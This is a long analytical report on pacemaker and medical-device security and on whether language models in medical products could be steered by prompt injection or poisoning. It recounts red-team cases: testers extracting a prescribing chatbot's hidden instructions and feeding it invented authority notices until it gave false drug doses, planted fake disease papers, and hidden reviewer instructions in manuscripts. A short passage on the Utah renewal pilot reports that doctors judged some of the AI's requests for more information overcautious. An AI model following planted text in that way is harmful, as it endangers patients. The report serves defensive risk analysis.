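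In January 2017 the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security confirmed flaws in St. Jude's home monitor, Merlin@home. According to a summary of the government's advisory by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, an attacker with "high skill" could intercept the monitor's connection and gain control of the devices linked to it. The advisory rated the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10, just below the 9.0 that counts as critical. Neither agency knew of an actual attack. St. Jude had released a fix for the monitor, but MedSec's chief executive pointed out that other flaws remained.

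The new setting in the opening story takes the same route. An attacker who controlled it would not need to deceive a language model.

At a security conference in August 2018, independent security researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts showed that a Medtronic programmer accepted software updates from the internet without properly checking that they were genuine. An attacker anywhere could tamper with an update, take over the programmer and use it to change a patient's treatment, although the programmer still had to be near the patient. The researchers had told Medtronic about the problem more than a year earlier and criticised how slowly it responded. Medtronic released a software update in October 2018, according to the FDA.

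### The 2017 pacemaker recall

By the summer of 2017, Abbott had bought St. Jude and developed new firmware for its pacemakers. The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), a notice dated 29 August, covers about 465,000 implanted devices in the United States. The update was legally a recall, but patients did not need to have their pacemakers removed, and the FDA advised against precautionary removal.

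The FDA confirmed that somebody other than the patient's doctor could access the pacemakers with commercially available equipment. That person could reprogram the device to drain its battery quickly or pace the heart wrongly. The new firmware required any equipment trying to communicate with the pacemaker to prove that it was authorised. An outside security firm verified that the update worked, according to *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

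Patients had to visit a clinic because the home monitor could not install the firmware. The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. It then returned to the patient's own settings. The FDA published the failure rates from the company's earlier updates, and the last column of the table applies those rates to all 465,000 devices.

| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases if every patient had the update |
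|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Loss of diagnostic data | none reported | not known |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

If 10% to 17% of the patients depended on pacing, as in the studies described earlier, one or two of those 14 would have been dependent. The FDA suggested updating dependent patients' pacemakers where staff could provide temporary pacing and a replacement generator. It left the decision to doctors and patients, who were to consider the patient's dependence on pacing, the age of the device and the patient's preference.

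The update had a 3 in 100,000 chance of disabling a pacemaker. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attack. When there are no cases among *n* independent devices, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is 0.65 in 100,000 here. So if every harmful attack had come to light, the update was riskier than the flaw had been until then. The argument for installing it was based on future risk, because the flaws were now public and the pacemakers would stay in use for years. A failure in a prepared clinic is also less dangerous than one at home.

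The FDA decided differently in June 2019, when it recommended that patients replace certain Medtronic insulin pumps with security flaws. A patient can change an external pump without surgery. Replacing a pacemaker requires an operation that has its own risks, so a device with a known flaw may stay in the patient's body for years.

### Two readings of the record

Security researchers have repeatedly found real flaws in implants, and repairs have been slow. Eight years after Halperin and colleagues published their results, Marin's team found that implants still typically used proprietary protocols with little or no security. St. Jude denied MedSec's claims, but the government later confirmed flaws in its products. The pacemaker update came a year after the Muddy Waters report, and an update covering the company's defibrillators took another eight months. According to CISA's 2018 advisory *Abbott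 Laboratories Defibrillator*, an attacker near the patient could gain unauthorised access to the defibrillators too.

Many flaws in medical devices came from basic mistakes. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a review of 140 public vulnerability records from 1999 to 2018 related to medical products. Poor password handling and weak control over who could use a device were among the most common problems. Working exploits for 18 of the vulnerabilities were already public.

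Manufacturers and many doctors stress how difficult an attack would be and how much patients gain from connected implants. Medtronic (2013) rated the risk to heart implants as low because an attacker would have to be close to the patient. In a review reported by Cardiovascular Business, Bryce Alexander and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada weighed the cybersecurity risks against the benefits of faster transfer of clinical information and real-time treatment management. In the guideline by Ferrick and colleagues, several heart rhythm societies endorse remote monitoring.

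Ordinary defects have done more harm than hackers. Abbott's 2018 firmware update for its defibrillators also addressed a fault in which lithium deposits drained the battery early. Cardiovascular Business' *Firmware upgrade fixes battery, cybersecurity issues with Abbott’s ICDs, CRT-Ds* links that fault to at least two deaths and reports no unauthorised access to any patient's device.

No confirmed case of harm seems to have emerged since. As of September 2026, the FDA knew of no injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents in any of the cases on its list, and of no device in clinical use that anyone had deliberately targeted. The list covers insulin pumps, infusion pumps and hospital monitors as well as implants. Its latest alert about a heart implant is the 2019 one on Conexus, and its latest about any device, from January 2025, is about patient monitors. Researchers are still finding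 new weaknesses, though. In 2026, Norwegian students showed that they could run their own code on a pacemaker.

The absence of known harm is good evidence that attacks on heart implants have been rare or nonexistent, but weaker evidence that they are difficult. A hospital that finds a drained battery or an odd setting would probably suspect a fault first, and if an elderly heart patient dies at home, doctors may never examine the pacemaker. Medtronic's argument about distance applies only to radio attacks. The flaws in the Merlin@home monitor and in Medtronic's own programmer, both confirmed after that statement, gave attackers a route through the internet.

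### Devices that trust their sensors

Attackers can also cause harm by falsifying the measurements on which a device's commands are based, without altering the commands themselves. Research on such false data injection has concentrated on devices that use machine learning, the broad class of AI in which a program learns patterns from data. Few of these devices use language models. Many take their inputs from cameras, scanners or glucose meters made by other companies, and the patient or clinic connects the parts.

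In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues selected 20 of the 521 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2022. For each, they looked for a published attack on the same kind of algorithm and for a known weakness in compatible equipment. They judged that a wrong output from eight of the devices could be fatal. For nine, they found a weakness in a compatible camera, scanner or other source of data. One example is IDx-DR, software that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. Its developer had assessed the security of the software but not of the retinal camera, which came with a computer running Windows 7.

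The team studied documents and had to guess the algorithm for six of the 20 devices. It acknowledged that an attack on a similar algorithm doesn't prove that the product is vulnerable. At least one match between a weakness and a device looks wrong, because the paper treats Conexus as a weakness in portable heart monitors that supply data to an AI program called CardioLogs, whereas the FDA describes it as a link between implants, their programmers and their home monitors.

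The team worked through one attack in detail, the altered glucose readings mentioned earlier. It involved an app that predicts a diabetic patient's blood sugar and recommends an insulin dose. The company behind the app keeps its algorithm secret, so the researchers substituted a published prediction model. They used eight weeks of recorded data from six patients. They assumed the attacker could intercept the Bluetooth signal from a glucose sensor and change its readings, and could see but not alter the patient's meals and insulin doses.

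Software then searched for false readings that would make the model predict high blood sugar when the true level was normal or dangerously low. It could choose values from 125 to 499 milligrams per decilitre for a fasting patient, and from 180 to 499 after a meal. The researchers measured prediction error as

RMSE = √( (1/*n*) × Σ (predictedᵢ − actualᵢ)² ).

The models' average error was about 18 milligrams per decilitre on genuine data. The false readings increased the error for every model, and in some cases all the predictions the attacker targeted came out as high. A patient who acted on such a prediction could take a fatal overdose of insulin.

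The experiment showed that false readings can mislead a model of this type. It didn't include the Bluetooth attack, the commercial app or an insulin pump. It is also weak evidence that machine learning made the patient more vulnerable. The attacker supplied high readings and the model predicted high blood sugar, but the same readings would also have misled a simple dose formula. Machine learning would matter more if the model made large errors in response to changes too small for a person or a simple check to notice.

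### What SAM found and what it inferred

The same research group developed a method for finding such attack routes before a product goes on sale. *SAM* (Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues, 2024) starts with a diagram of the sensors, the AI software, the patient and everything that passes data between them. The analyst lists the technology in each part, and a program searches public databases for known vulnerabilities. A language model then describes how an attacker might use one of these vulnerabilities to feed the AI false data, and what would happen to the patient.

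The researchers tried SAM on two products, an insulin-dose app called d-Nav and ABMD, which measures bone density from CT scans. For d-Nav's Wi-Fi connection, a keyword search returned 593 vulnerability records, but this is not a count of weaknesses in d-Nav itself. The researchers checked one scenario per product by hand, without carrying out any attacks, and judged 84% to 96% of the steps correct, depending on the language model that had written them.

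The newer version filters its search results. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied it to five devices and retrieved 165 recent vulnerability records. A language model selected 57 as useful for injecting false data, and the researchers confirmed 36 of those, 14 of which had no fix yet. This shorter list is more useful to a manufacturer than one of several hundred, but a relevant vulnerability is only one step of an attack.

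SAMD's headline accuracy of 95.3% overstates how certain its scenarios are. Two other language models judged the scenarios. The figure also gives each of the five devices equal weight, although one device accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios. Overall, 32 of the 36 scenarios passed, or 89%. One example that the researchers reviewed themselves attributes a well-known Microsoft Windows flaw to a Linux computer.

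| Work | Devices | Demonstrated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* | 20 on paper, one simulated | False readings misled a substitute model | That the real products would fail the same way |
| Hallajiyan and colleagues, SAM | 2 | A language model can write mostly plausible attack steps | That the attacks would work |
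| *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* | 5 | A search tool found relevant published attacks for four of the devices | That those attacks would work on the products themselves |
| Hallajiyan and colleagues, SAMD | 5 | 36 known vulnerabilities could help to falsify data | That attackers could combine them into working attacks |

The four papers come from overlapping teams and share methods and example devices, so they aren't four independent confirmations. Together they give manufacturers good reason to examine the equipment around an AI device, but they don't show how often an attack on a real device would succeed.

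An ordinary pacemaker has fewer openings of this kind than an insulin app, because its main measurement comes through leads that attach directly to the generator and that the patient doesn't buy separately. A manufacturer would add openings if it let a model on its server also use data from a smartwatch, a home blood-pressure cuff or other clinics' records, since it did not build those sources and could not fully check them.

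Elnawawy and colleagues also note that two minor weaknesses can be serious when combined. An attacker who can only read the commands sent to an insulin pump seems to pose little risk, but one who can also falsify glucose readings could use those commands to choose more effective false values. Similarly, an attacker who could read a patient's pacemaker reports would know what a believable false note should contain.

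### Whether a language model would help the attacker

Suppose an attacker has a chance *c* of gaining enough access to send the implant a harmful setting directly. For the indirect route, let *t* be the chance of getting hostile text in front of the language model and *s* the chance that the model then produces the harmful setting. If the implant would accept the setting either way, the language model improves the attacker's odds only when

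*t* × *s* > *c*.

When both attacks need the same access, *t* and *c* are equal. Since *s* can't be more than 1, going through the language model never improves the attacker's chances, and usually lowers them by adding a step that can fail. It helps only if planting text is more than 1/*s* times as likely to succeed as gaining direct access. At the 94.4% success rate that Lee, Jun and colleagues found with small commercial models, planting text would have to be more than about 1.06 times as likely to succeed. At the 2.0% reported for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, it would have to be more than 50 times as likely. Neither test involved pacemaker settings, so these figures only illustrate the range.

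| What the attacker controls | Direct attack | What a language model would add |
|---|---|---|
| A radio near the patient | Commands to a vulnerable implant | Nothing |
| A programmer or home monitor | Commands from authorised equipment | Nothing |
| The manufacturer's server | False reports, or new settings if the server can send them | Possibly a cover story |
| Text in one patient's record | A false note that might mislead a doctor | A route to the settings without a doctor |
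| A guideline used for many patients | False advice that might mislead many doctors | The same route for many patients |

For some people, planting text could easily be 50 times easier than forging a radio command. A clerk at an outside clinic can write a note but probably doesn't know how to forge a command, so *c* is close to zero for the clerk and *t* is not. In the remote-control version, people with ordinary access to records could try to control a pacemaker through the model, so more people could attempt an attack. In the advisory version, the clerk's attack would work only if the cardiologist also accepted the model's advice.

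A language model could also increase the scale of an attack. An attacker using a radio has to get within range of each patient, while one hostile guideline could reach a thousand patients in a single night. But an attacker who took over the manufacturer's server or its software updates might do the same with ordinary code. A cluster of failures could also alert the manufacturer, as it could with a backdoor that many patients' data would trigger.

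Concealment is probably a greater advantage when the target is one person. After a radio attack, the clinic might find a setting that no doctor had ordered and no visit could explain. If a language model had chosen the setting, the server's log would show an authorised change, perhaps with a sensible medical reason. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that even professionals may struggle to recognise a wrong output, because healthy and sick bodies vary so much, and that patients at home are less likely to notice one. However, the hostile note would usually remain in the record, where an investigator who knew to look for it could find it. An attacker who instead altered the implant's measurements on their way to the server might leave less evidence.

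Investigators would also find it harder to identify the attacker. A radio attacker has to be near the victim, where witnesses may see them or cameras may record them. A note in a hospital record normally shows which account was used to write it, but the attacker could have stolen that account. False text on a public website might have no identifiable author.

Software often fails without an attacker, so an attack on a medical device might not raise suspicion of a crime. The 2025 paper's list of AI-device recalls includes BodyGuardian Heart, a remote heart-monitoring kit that had a problem with the data it sent to the monitoring centre. If a language model selected a dangerous setting, the manufacturer might first look for a similar fault. Hallajiyan and colleagues note that a manufacturer may be held liable for harm from manipulated inputs, even if the weakness was in another company's product.

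Better security against direct attacks would make the language model relatively more attractive to attackers. Abbott's 2017 firmware lowers *c* for someone with a radio, because the pacemaker now rejects equipment that can't prove it is authorised. It doesn't affect *t* or *s*. As the FDA describes it, the check establishes whether the sender has permission but doesn't assess whether the setting is right for the patient. If a manufacturer let a language model send settings through the home monitor, a harmful setting would come from an authorised sender.

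## Language models in medical products today, and the record of incidents

No manufacturer is known to let a language model choose a pacemaker's settings. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI, the kind of AI that produces new text or images. But language models reach patients in other ways, and a few already play a part in treatment decisions.

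### What regulators have authorised

Most authorised AI devices analyse medical images. The software company GigHz (2026) summarised its founder's study of 1,430 entries, dated 1995 to 2025, in the FDA's public list of these devices. The FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 (76.5%), and the cardiovascular and neurology panels together had reviewed about 200 more. Authorisations rose from fewer than two a year before 2015 to 331 in 2025. The FDA states that its list is not comprehensive, and an entry doesn't show that any hospital uses the device.

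In September 2026, the FDA cleared a program derived from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Language models are foundation models too, but this program finds and marks suspected abnormalities on X-rays, so its clearance is consistent with the FDA's count.

The position in the United States seems to have been the same at the start of November. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, doctors and companies had sent hundreds of comments on the discussion paper the FDA (2026) published in August. The agency still had to develop its policy.

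European rules are separate, and at least two companies have announced certification under them for advisory products. In November 2026 a2z Radiology AI announced a certificate for software that detects 182 kinds of finding on CT scans. A hospital's reporting system can turn the software's list of findings into a draft report, which a radiologist reviews. The company doesn't describe the software as a language model. In 2025 a German company announced certification for Prof. Valmed, a tool that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from a library of medical documents.

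### Ways around an authorisation

Press reports of FDA breakthrough designations are easy to misread as approvals. A designation gives a company closer contact with FDA reviewers while it develops a device, but doesn't allow the company to sell it. Aidoc received one for First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai then received one for a similar product in November, according to its release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

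Under the TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), the FDA can agree not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, for about 40 manufacturers, according to Mondaq's *TEMPO Pilot Enrollment Begins* (2026). Each manufacturer collects data while patients use its device, shares the data with the FDA and later files a marketing application. The pilot covers conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression. Heart-rhythm disorders are not among the examples, so a pacemaker would probably not qualify.

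One participant, Limbic, planned to launch Unpacked on 27 August 2026 for people with depression or anxiety who are covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. In this service, an AI voice agent conducts scheduled therapy sessions by telephone. According to the company's press release, licensed clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time, and can change or take over the treatment. The product is advisory because the agent can only talk, but patients hear its words before a clinician has reviewed them. Yesil Science's summary of the pilot, *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), mentions critics who object that the companies largely define their own safety boundaries.

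Some functions need no application. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to analyse users' data and give personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that the feature required no premarket submission. A lawyer quoted in the same article described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Dexcom is also in TEMPO with a separate programme intended to help screen for diabetes and guide people with prediabetes. The FDA (2026) mentions "AI insights" in that programme but does not specify the kind of AI.

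### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in letting an AI system's output change treatment. The Stanford summary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce certain professional rules against Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The pilot began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

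Physicians have to approve the system's first 250 decisions in each category of drugs, according to ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*, although news reports often called the system autonomous. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases it asked for more information or tests, and the doctors considered these requests overcautious 31% of the time.

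At those rates, every 1,000 requests would include about 65 renewals that the AI recommended and a doctor did not endorse. Some of those disagreements may have been minor, and the figures come from a limited number of cases and from doctors participating in the programme. They still give a rough idea of how often the review makes a difference when there is no attack.

A newer pilot reduces physician review much sooner. Since October 2026, Nolla Health's app has selected acne treatments from photographs and a medical history. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of review. At first, a physician approves each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. After 100 patients, the app sends prescriptions without approval, and the physician reviews them weekly. After another 400 patients, the physician only has to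 check a tenth of the prescriptions each month, so the rest may go unchecked.

Nolla's app can choose among only eight creams and gels. The other renewal service that Utah approved, August AI, can't start a new drug or change a dose, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). An equivalent pacemaker product could only renew the current settings or choose from a short list of mild changes. But even a small change to a pacemaker's settings, unlike a choice of acne cream, can be dangerous for a patient who depends on the device.

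### GPT-4o and pacemaker recordings

The published work closest to the pacemaker scenario is *Large Language Models in Intracardiac Electrogram Interpretation* (Bozyel, Duman and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on reading recordings from the first 20 pacemaker cases in a European textbook. Each case included an electrogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that the implant makes from inside the heart.

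The researchers first gave the model only a picture of the recording. In later rounds, a week apart, they added the patient's history and device settings, then a question, and finally a list of possible answers. They repeated the series in a second month. Two device specialists graded the answers, and a third settled disagreements. In the first two rounds, the specialists graded ten features, such as the pacing mode and the timing between beats.

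| What GPT-4o received | Correct, first month | Correct, second month |
|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 57% | 52% |
| Recording, history and settings | 66% | 59.5% |
| The same, with an open question | 30% | 30% |
| The same, with multiple-choice answers | 25% | 50% |

The second-month figures in the first two rows are averages of the paper's scores for the ten features.

Bozyel and colleagues conclude that clinical context improved the model's accuracy. In the first month, nearly all of the improvement came from two features. The share of correct answers rose from 35% to 85% for the pacing mode and from 55% to 90% for the number of heart chambers the device uses. The added settings probably included or implied both answers. The average for the other eight features rose only from 60% to 60.6%.

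The paper also gives a score of only 10% for identifying malfunctions, which may be misleading. In each round, 30 of the 200 grades (15%) were "non-relevant", a category for cases with no real or apparent malfunction. If all 30 belonged to the two features about malfunctions, only ten grades remained for those features, and the model got seven right without context and eight with it. That would be a much better result, though from very few cases.

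The model did badly in the last two rounds, where the questions were closer to a clinical decision. Its multiple-choice score rose from 5 to 10 out of 20 between the two months, although the cases and the model were the same. A clinic could not rely on a tool that varied so much.

*Translating Multimodal Intelligence into Cardiac Diagnostics* (2026), a letter to the journal, raises further problems. The correct answers came from a teaching book instead of the devices' logs, and manufacturers' algorithms differ in ways that affect interpretation. The single accuracy figure counts harmless mistakes the same as ones that could lead to a wrong treatment, such as missing that the pacemaker is withholding pulses. The letter also criticises the lack of confidence intervals and of the prompt details that other researchers would need to repeat the test.

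GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models may do better. The experiment included no attacker and no connection to an implant. A product based on the experiment would be advisory. If it received recordings as pictures, they could contain hidden text that reaches the model, as in the cancer-image experiment.

### Heart monitors, brain implants and insulin

Medtronic already uses cloud-based AI on data from implants, but not a language model. Its AccuRhythm software works with small heart monitors that sit under the skin and can't pace the heart. When a monitor flags a possible irregular rhythm or a pause, neural networks on the company's servers re-examine the recording and filter out probable false alarms. These networks classify signals and have no text input, so an attacker can't insert written instructions. Poisoned training data or falsified measurements could still make them discard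 a real alarm. That might delay treatment, such as a pacemaker for somebody whose heart pauses, but it could not change a device's settings.

Two companies have linked chatbots to brain implants. Synchron, whose implant lets paralysed people control a computer, announced in 2024 that it was using an OpenAI model to suggest replies in conversations. The user selects one through the implant. In 2025 a man with a Neuralink implant used xAI's chatbot Grok in a similar way. In both cases the model produces text and doesn't alter how the implant works. A hostile message from the other person could influence the suggestions. The user still chooses what to send, but a user who can't speak might find it slow to correct a wrong reply.

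Connecting a language model to an insulin pump would be more dangerous, because the pump can immediately deliver a dose based on the model's output. Commercial pumps that adjust insulin automatically use control algorithms, not language models. Dexcom sells its over-the-counter sensors to people who don't take insulin, so the wellness feature has no dose to change. Doctronic's pilot includes diabetes drugs but excludes injectable ones, according to ICT&health. A patient could still ask a public chatbot how much insulin to take and follow the answer, and the pump wouldn't block the dose if it was within the pump's limits.

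| Product or experiment | What the output can change | Closest version |
|---|---|---|
| First Read and other report-drafting tools | Text that a radiologist checks | Advisory |
| Limbic's Unpacked | What a patient hears in therapy | Advisory, with some review afterwards |
| Dexcom's wellness feature | A user's habits | Advisory |
| Doctronic's renewals | Whether a patient gets more of the same drug | Advisory while doctors approve each one |
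| Nolla's acne prescriptions | Which cream or gel a patient gets | Similar to remote control once prior review ends, but with no device |
| GPT-4o reading electrograms | Nothing outside the experiment | Advisory, if it became a product |
| AccuRhythm | Which alerts a clinic receives | None, because it is not a language model |
| Synchron's and Neuralink's chat functions | Suggested sentences | Advisory |

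None of these models runs inside an implant or sends settings to one. The table includes Nolla because of how its output takes effect, although HealthDay does not describe Nolla's software as a language model.

### The Doctronic test

The best-documented manipulation of a medical chatbot in public use took place in January 2026, shortly after the Utah pilot began. Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security tools, tested Doctronic's public chatbot. *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mindgard made the chatbot repeat false claims about vaccines, describe methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment, and give the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin as three times the usual amount.

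MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) describes how the testers got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and learned that its knowledge ended in June 2024. They then gave it invented announcements from a medical authority, supposedly issued after that date. The chatbot could not check them and treated them as new guidance. False information had also worked better than open commands in Watson and colleagues' tests on industrial documents.

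Mindgard reported the problem to Doctronic on 23 January and received an automated message two days later that the issue was resolved. On 27 January, Mindgard reported that the flaws remained, and Doctronic's support system closed that report as well.

Doctronic's main reply was that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Its co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah system takes the list of drugs from a patient's records, can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. It excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin. The manipulated conversation affected only the tester's session. Utah's AI office agreed that the findings did not apply to the renewal system.

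If Pavelle's description is accurate, the attack met the third of the five conditions and failed at the fourth, because ordinary software would not turn the chatbot's words into a prescription. Mindgard replied that it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate system existed. No one has published an independent test of the renewal system, so the evidence that it resists such attacks consists of statements by the company and the state office, both of which want the pilot to succeed. Mindgard, in turn, profits from publicity about such flaws.

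A fixed drug list does not remove every risk. Axios notes that a malicious user might influence refill recommendations or medical summaries within a session. For example, a patient could get the chatbot to dismiss a side effect that should stop a renewal. The patient could also lie about the side effect, which can deceive a human doctor too.

In this test the attacker was the user, whereas in the pacemaker scenario somebody else would have to get text into the patient's data. The chatbot's failure is evidence that medical products on the market can have the weakness found in laboratories, but it is not evidence that a stranger could have used that weakness against another patient.

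### An invented disease and other attacks in public

Chatbots have already passed false medical text from the public web to ordinary users. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted papers about it on a preprint website, where researchers share work before peer review. The papers thanked a professor with a laboratory aboard the starship *Enterprise* and carried a notice that everything in them was made up. According to Science and Culture Today's *Beware of These Two Sources of Bad Medical Advice* (2026), which retells another outlet's summary of a report in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called the condition rare and intriguing, Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light from screens, and ChatGPT confirmed the diagnosis.

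It is unclear from the retelling whether the chatbots had learned about bixonimania in training, which would be data poisoning, or found the papers by searching the web, which would be closer to the false guidelines in Lee, Jang and Choi's experiment. Either way, the team needed no access to any company's systems. False claims about pacemakers would probably be harder to plant, because accurate text about pacemakers exists to contradict them, and there was none about bixonimania.

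At least one research paper was retracted as a result, but the account describes no harm to patients. The experiment is relevant to advisory products because a chatbot that gives a worried user a false diagnosis could delay proper care. The same technique would not let an attacker choose a victim or a pacing rate.

Indirect injection has also been used outside the laboratory. In 2025, journalists at Nikkei found research manuscripts containing hidden text that asked AI reviewers for favourable reports. The writers had put the instruction in a document they expected someone else's model to read. An attacker could use the same method against a patient by hiding instructions in a clinic note, but no such case seems to have become public.

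### Why the absence of reported harm is weak evidence

No public report appears to attribute a patient's injury or death to prompt injection or data poisoning. This is unsurprising for the remote-control version of the scenario, because there are no known products to attack. The lack of reports is harder to interpret for chatbots and advisory tools, which many people use.

To identify an attack that injured a patient, someone would have to notice that the model's answer was wrong, connect it with the injury, and find evidence that an attacker had caused the error. Language models also give bad advice without any attack, so an investigator would need the complete input the model received, including any documents that software had added. A hospital might not have kept this input, and a patient who used a public chatbot at home might not mention the conversation to a doctor. Poisoning would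 be even harder to identify, since the false text might have entered the training data years earlier.

If *n* people use a product, an attack harms a share *r* of them, and each harmed person has a chance *d* of appearing in a public report as the victim of an attack, the expected number of reports is

*n* × *r* × *d*.

With no reports, the rule applied earlier to the recalled pacemakers gives an upper limit for *r* of about 3/(*n* × *d*). As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people use a product and one in 20 harmful attacks is reported. The upper limit would then be 0.6%, or 60 harmed people.

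The chance that an incident gets reported also differs between products. TEMPO requires companies to collect and share data on how their devices perform, which should help the FDA notice when patients do badly, though it won't necessarily show why. Public chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority, according to MedTech Dive, so an injury linked to one might never enter the agency's records of device problems.

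## Safeguards and rules between a model's output and the patient

Suppose the hostile sentence in the woman's file has worked. It claimed that her heart now keeps a good rhythm on its own, and the model on the manufacturer's server has output a lower rate limit of 40 beats a minute instead of 60. Pacing at 40 would give her only two-thirds of the beats her doctors intended. That would not stop her heart, but it could make her faint on the stairs. The new limit is still text on a server, and several safeguards could keep it from reaching her.

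### The route of a harmful setting

Ordinary software on the server has to recognise the model's text as a request before acting on it. The software can reject a request in the wrong format or a number outside a permitted range. A lower rate limit of 40 beats per minute would pass, because doctors choose it for some patients. If the manufacturer requires approval, the request then waits for a clinician. Otherwise the server sends it to the home monitor, which passes it to the implant.

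The implant checks whether the sender is authorised, as Abbott's pacemakers have done since the 2017 firmware update. The new limit passes this check because it comes from the manufacturer's own server.

The pacemaker then checks the value and accepts only settings that its designers built in. For the lower rate, these typically run from about 30 to well over 100 beats a minute. The range is wide because the same product has to suit people who need only an occasional paced beat and people who need every beat paced.

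Runaway protection is a separate circuit that caps how fast the generator can fire, in case a broken component makes the main circuit run out of control. In Boston Scientific's pacemakers, the cap is 205 beats a minute. No model output can change this limit, so it rules out the most extreme rapid pacing. But 205 is still far too fast for an elderly woman at rest, and the cap doesn't prevent pacing that is too slow.

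Pacemakers also have a backup mode, a set of simple settings that takes over when the device detects a fault in its own memory or software. Abbott's pacemakers ran in backup mode during the 2017 update. The backup mode would not start in response to a limit of 40, because that is not a fault. It also does not suit every patient. In December 2024, Boston Scientific warned that some of its older Accolade pacemakers could switch to their backup mode permanently. In that mode, the device can mistake signals from the chest muscles for heartbeats and withhold its pulses. The FDA reported two deaths associated with the problem.

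The last safeguard is monitoring. The implant's next transmission would include the new limit and a record of slower pacing. The clinic could then restore the old setting, but the woman might already have fallen.

| Safeguard | What it checks | A lower limit of 40 | A suppressed alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Whether the sender is authorised | Passes | No effect |
| Range check | Whether the device offers the setting | Passes | No effect |
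| Cap on pacing rate | Whether pulses come too fast | Passes | No effect |
| Backup mode | Whether the device has a fault | Does not start | No effect |
| Clinician's approval | Whether the setting suits the patient | May stop it | No effect, because there is nothing to approve |
| Later monitoring | What the implant has been doing | May reveal it afterwards | Fails if the same model sorts the alerts |

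### Whether fixed limits make the model harmless

An engineer could reply that the manufacturer has chosen the implant's limits badly. If the implant refused every dangerous setting, an attacker could obtain only safe ones, however easily the model followed hostile text. This is the best argument for connecting a language model to a pacemaker, because it doesn't require anyone to solve prompt injection or find a hidden backdoor, and engineers can test every permitted value in advance.

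The difficulty is that "safe" depends on the patient. Let *S* be the set of settings the implant accepts from the model, and let *A*ᵢ be the set that is safe for patient *i*. The limits protect all *n* patients only if

*S* ⊆ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ,

which means that every accepted setting has to be safe for every patient. To use invented numbers, suppose one patient is safe with a lower limit anywhere from 60 to 90 and another with one from 40 to 65. Only limits from 60 to 65 are safe for both. A third patient who needs at least 70 leaves no common setting at all. A manufacturer that uses one set of limits for everybody must therefore either accept settings that would harm some patients or leave the model almost nothing to adjust.

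Much of the argument would hold if limits were set for each patient. During a clinic visit, the woman's doctor could use the programmer to allow remote changes only between 55 and 75 beats a minute. If the implant stored those limits where no remote command could alter them, it would reject a change to 40 regardless of the model's input.

To choose the limits, the doctor needs to know how the patient's heart behaves without pacing. The implant's own record is not enough, because a pacemaker that fires 99% of the time may belong to somebody with no natural rhythm or to somebody whose natural rhythm is just slower than the lower limit. To tell them apart, staff have to reduce the pacing and watch what the heart does. When the Florida practice ran its trial, the approved uses of remote programming excluded this test. The doctor also needs to know the weakest pulse that reliably makes the heart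 contract, because a weaker pulse achieves nothing. Both the natural rhythm and the required pulse strength can change as the patient's disease progresses, so the clinic would have to renew the limits from time to time.

Two design mistakes could undo the protection. If the checking software takes its facts from the same records as the model, the false note about the woman's rhythm would both mislead the model and widen the limits. If the software restricts only the size of each change, a model that can lower the rate by no more than 2 beats per minute each night could still take it from 60 to 40 in ten nights. The software therefore has to measure changes from the doctor's last setting rather than the model's.

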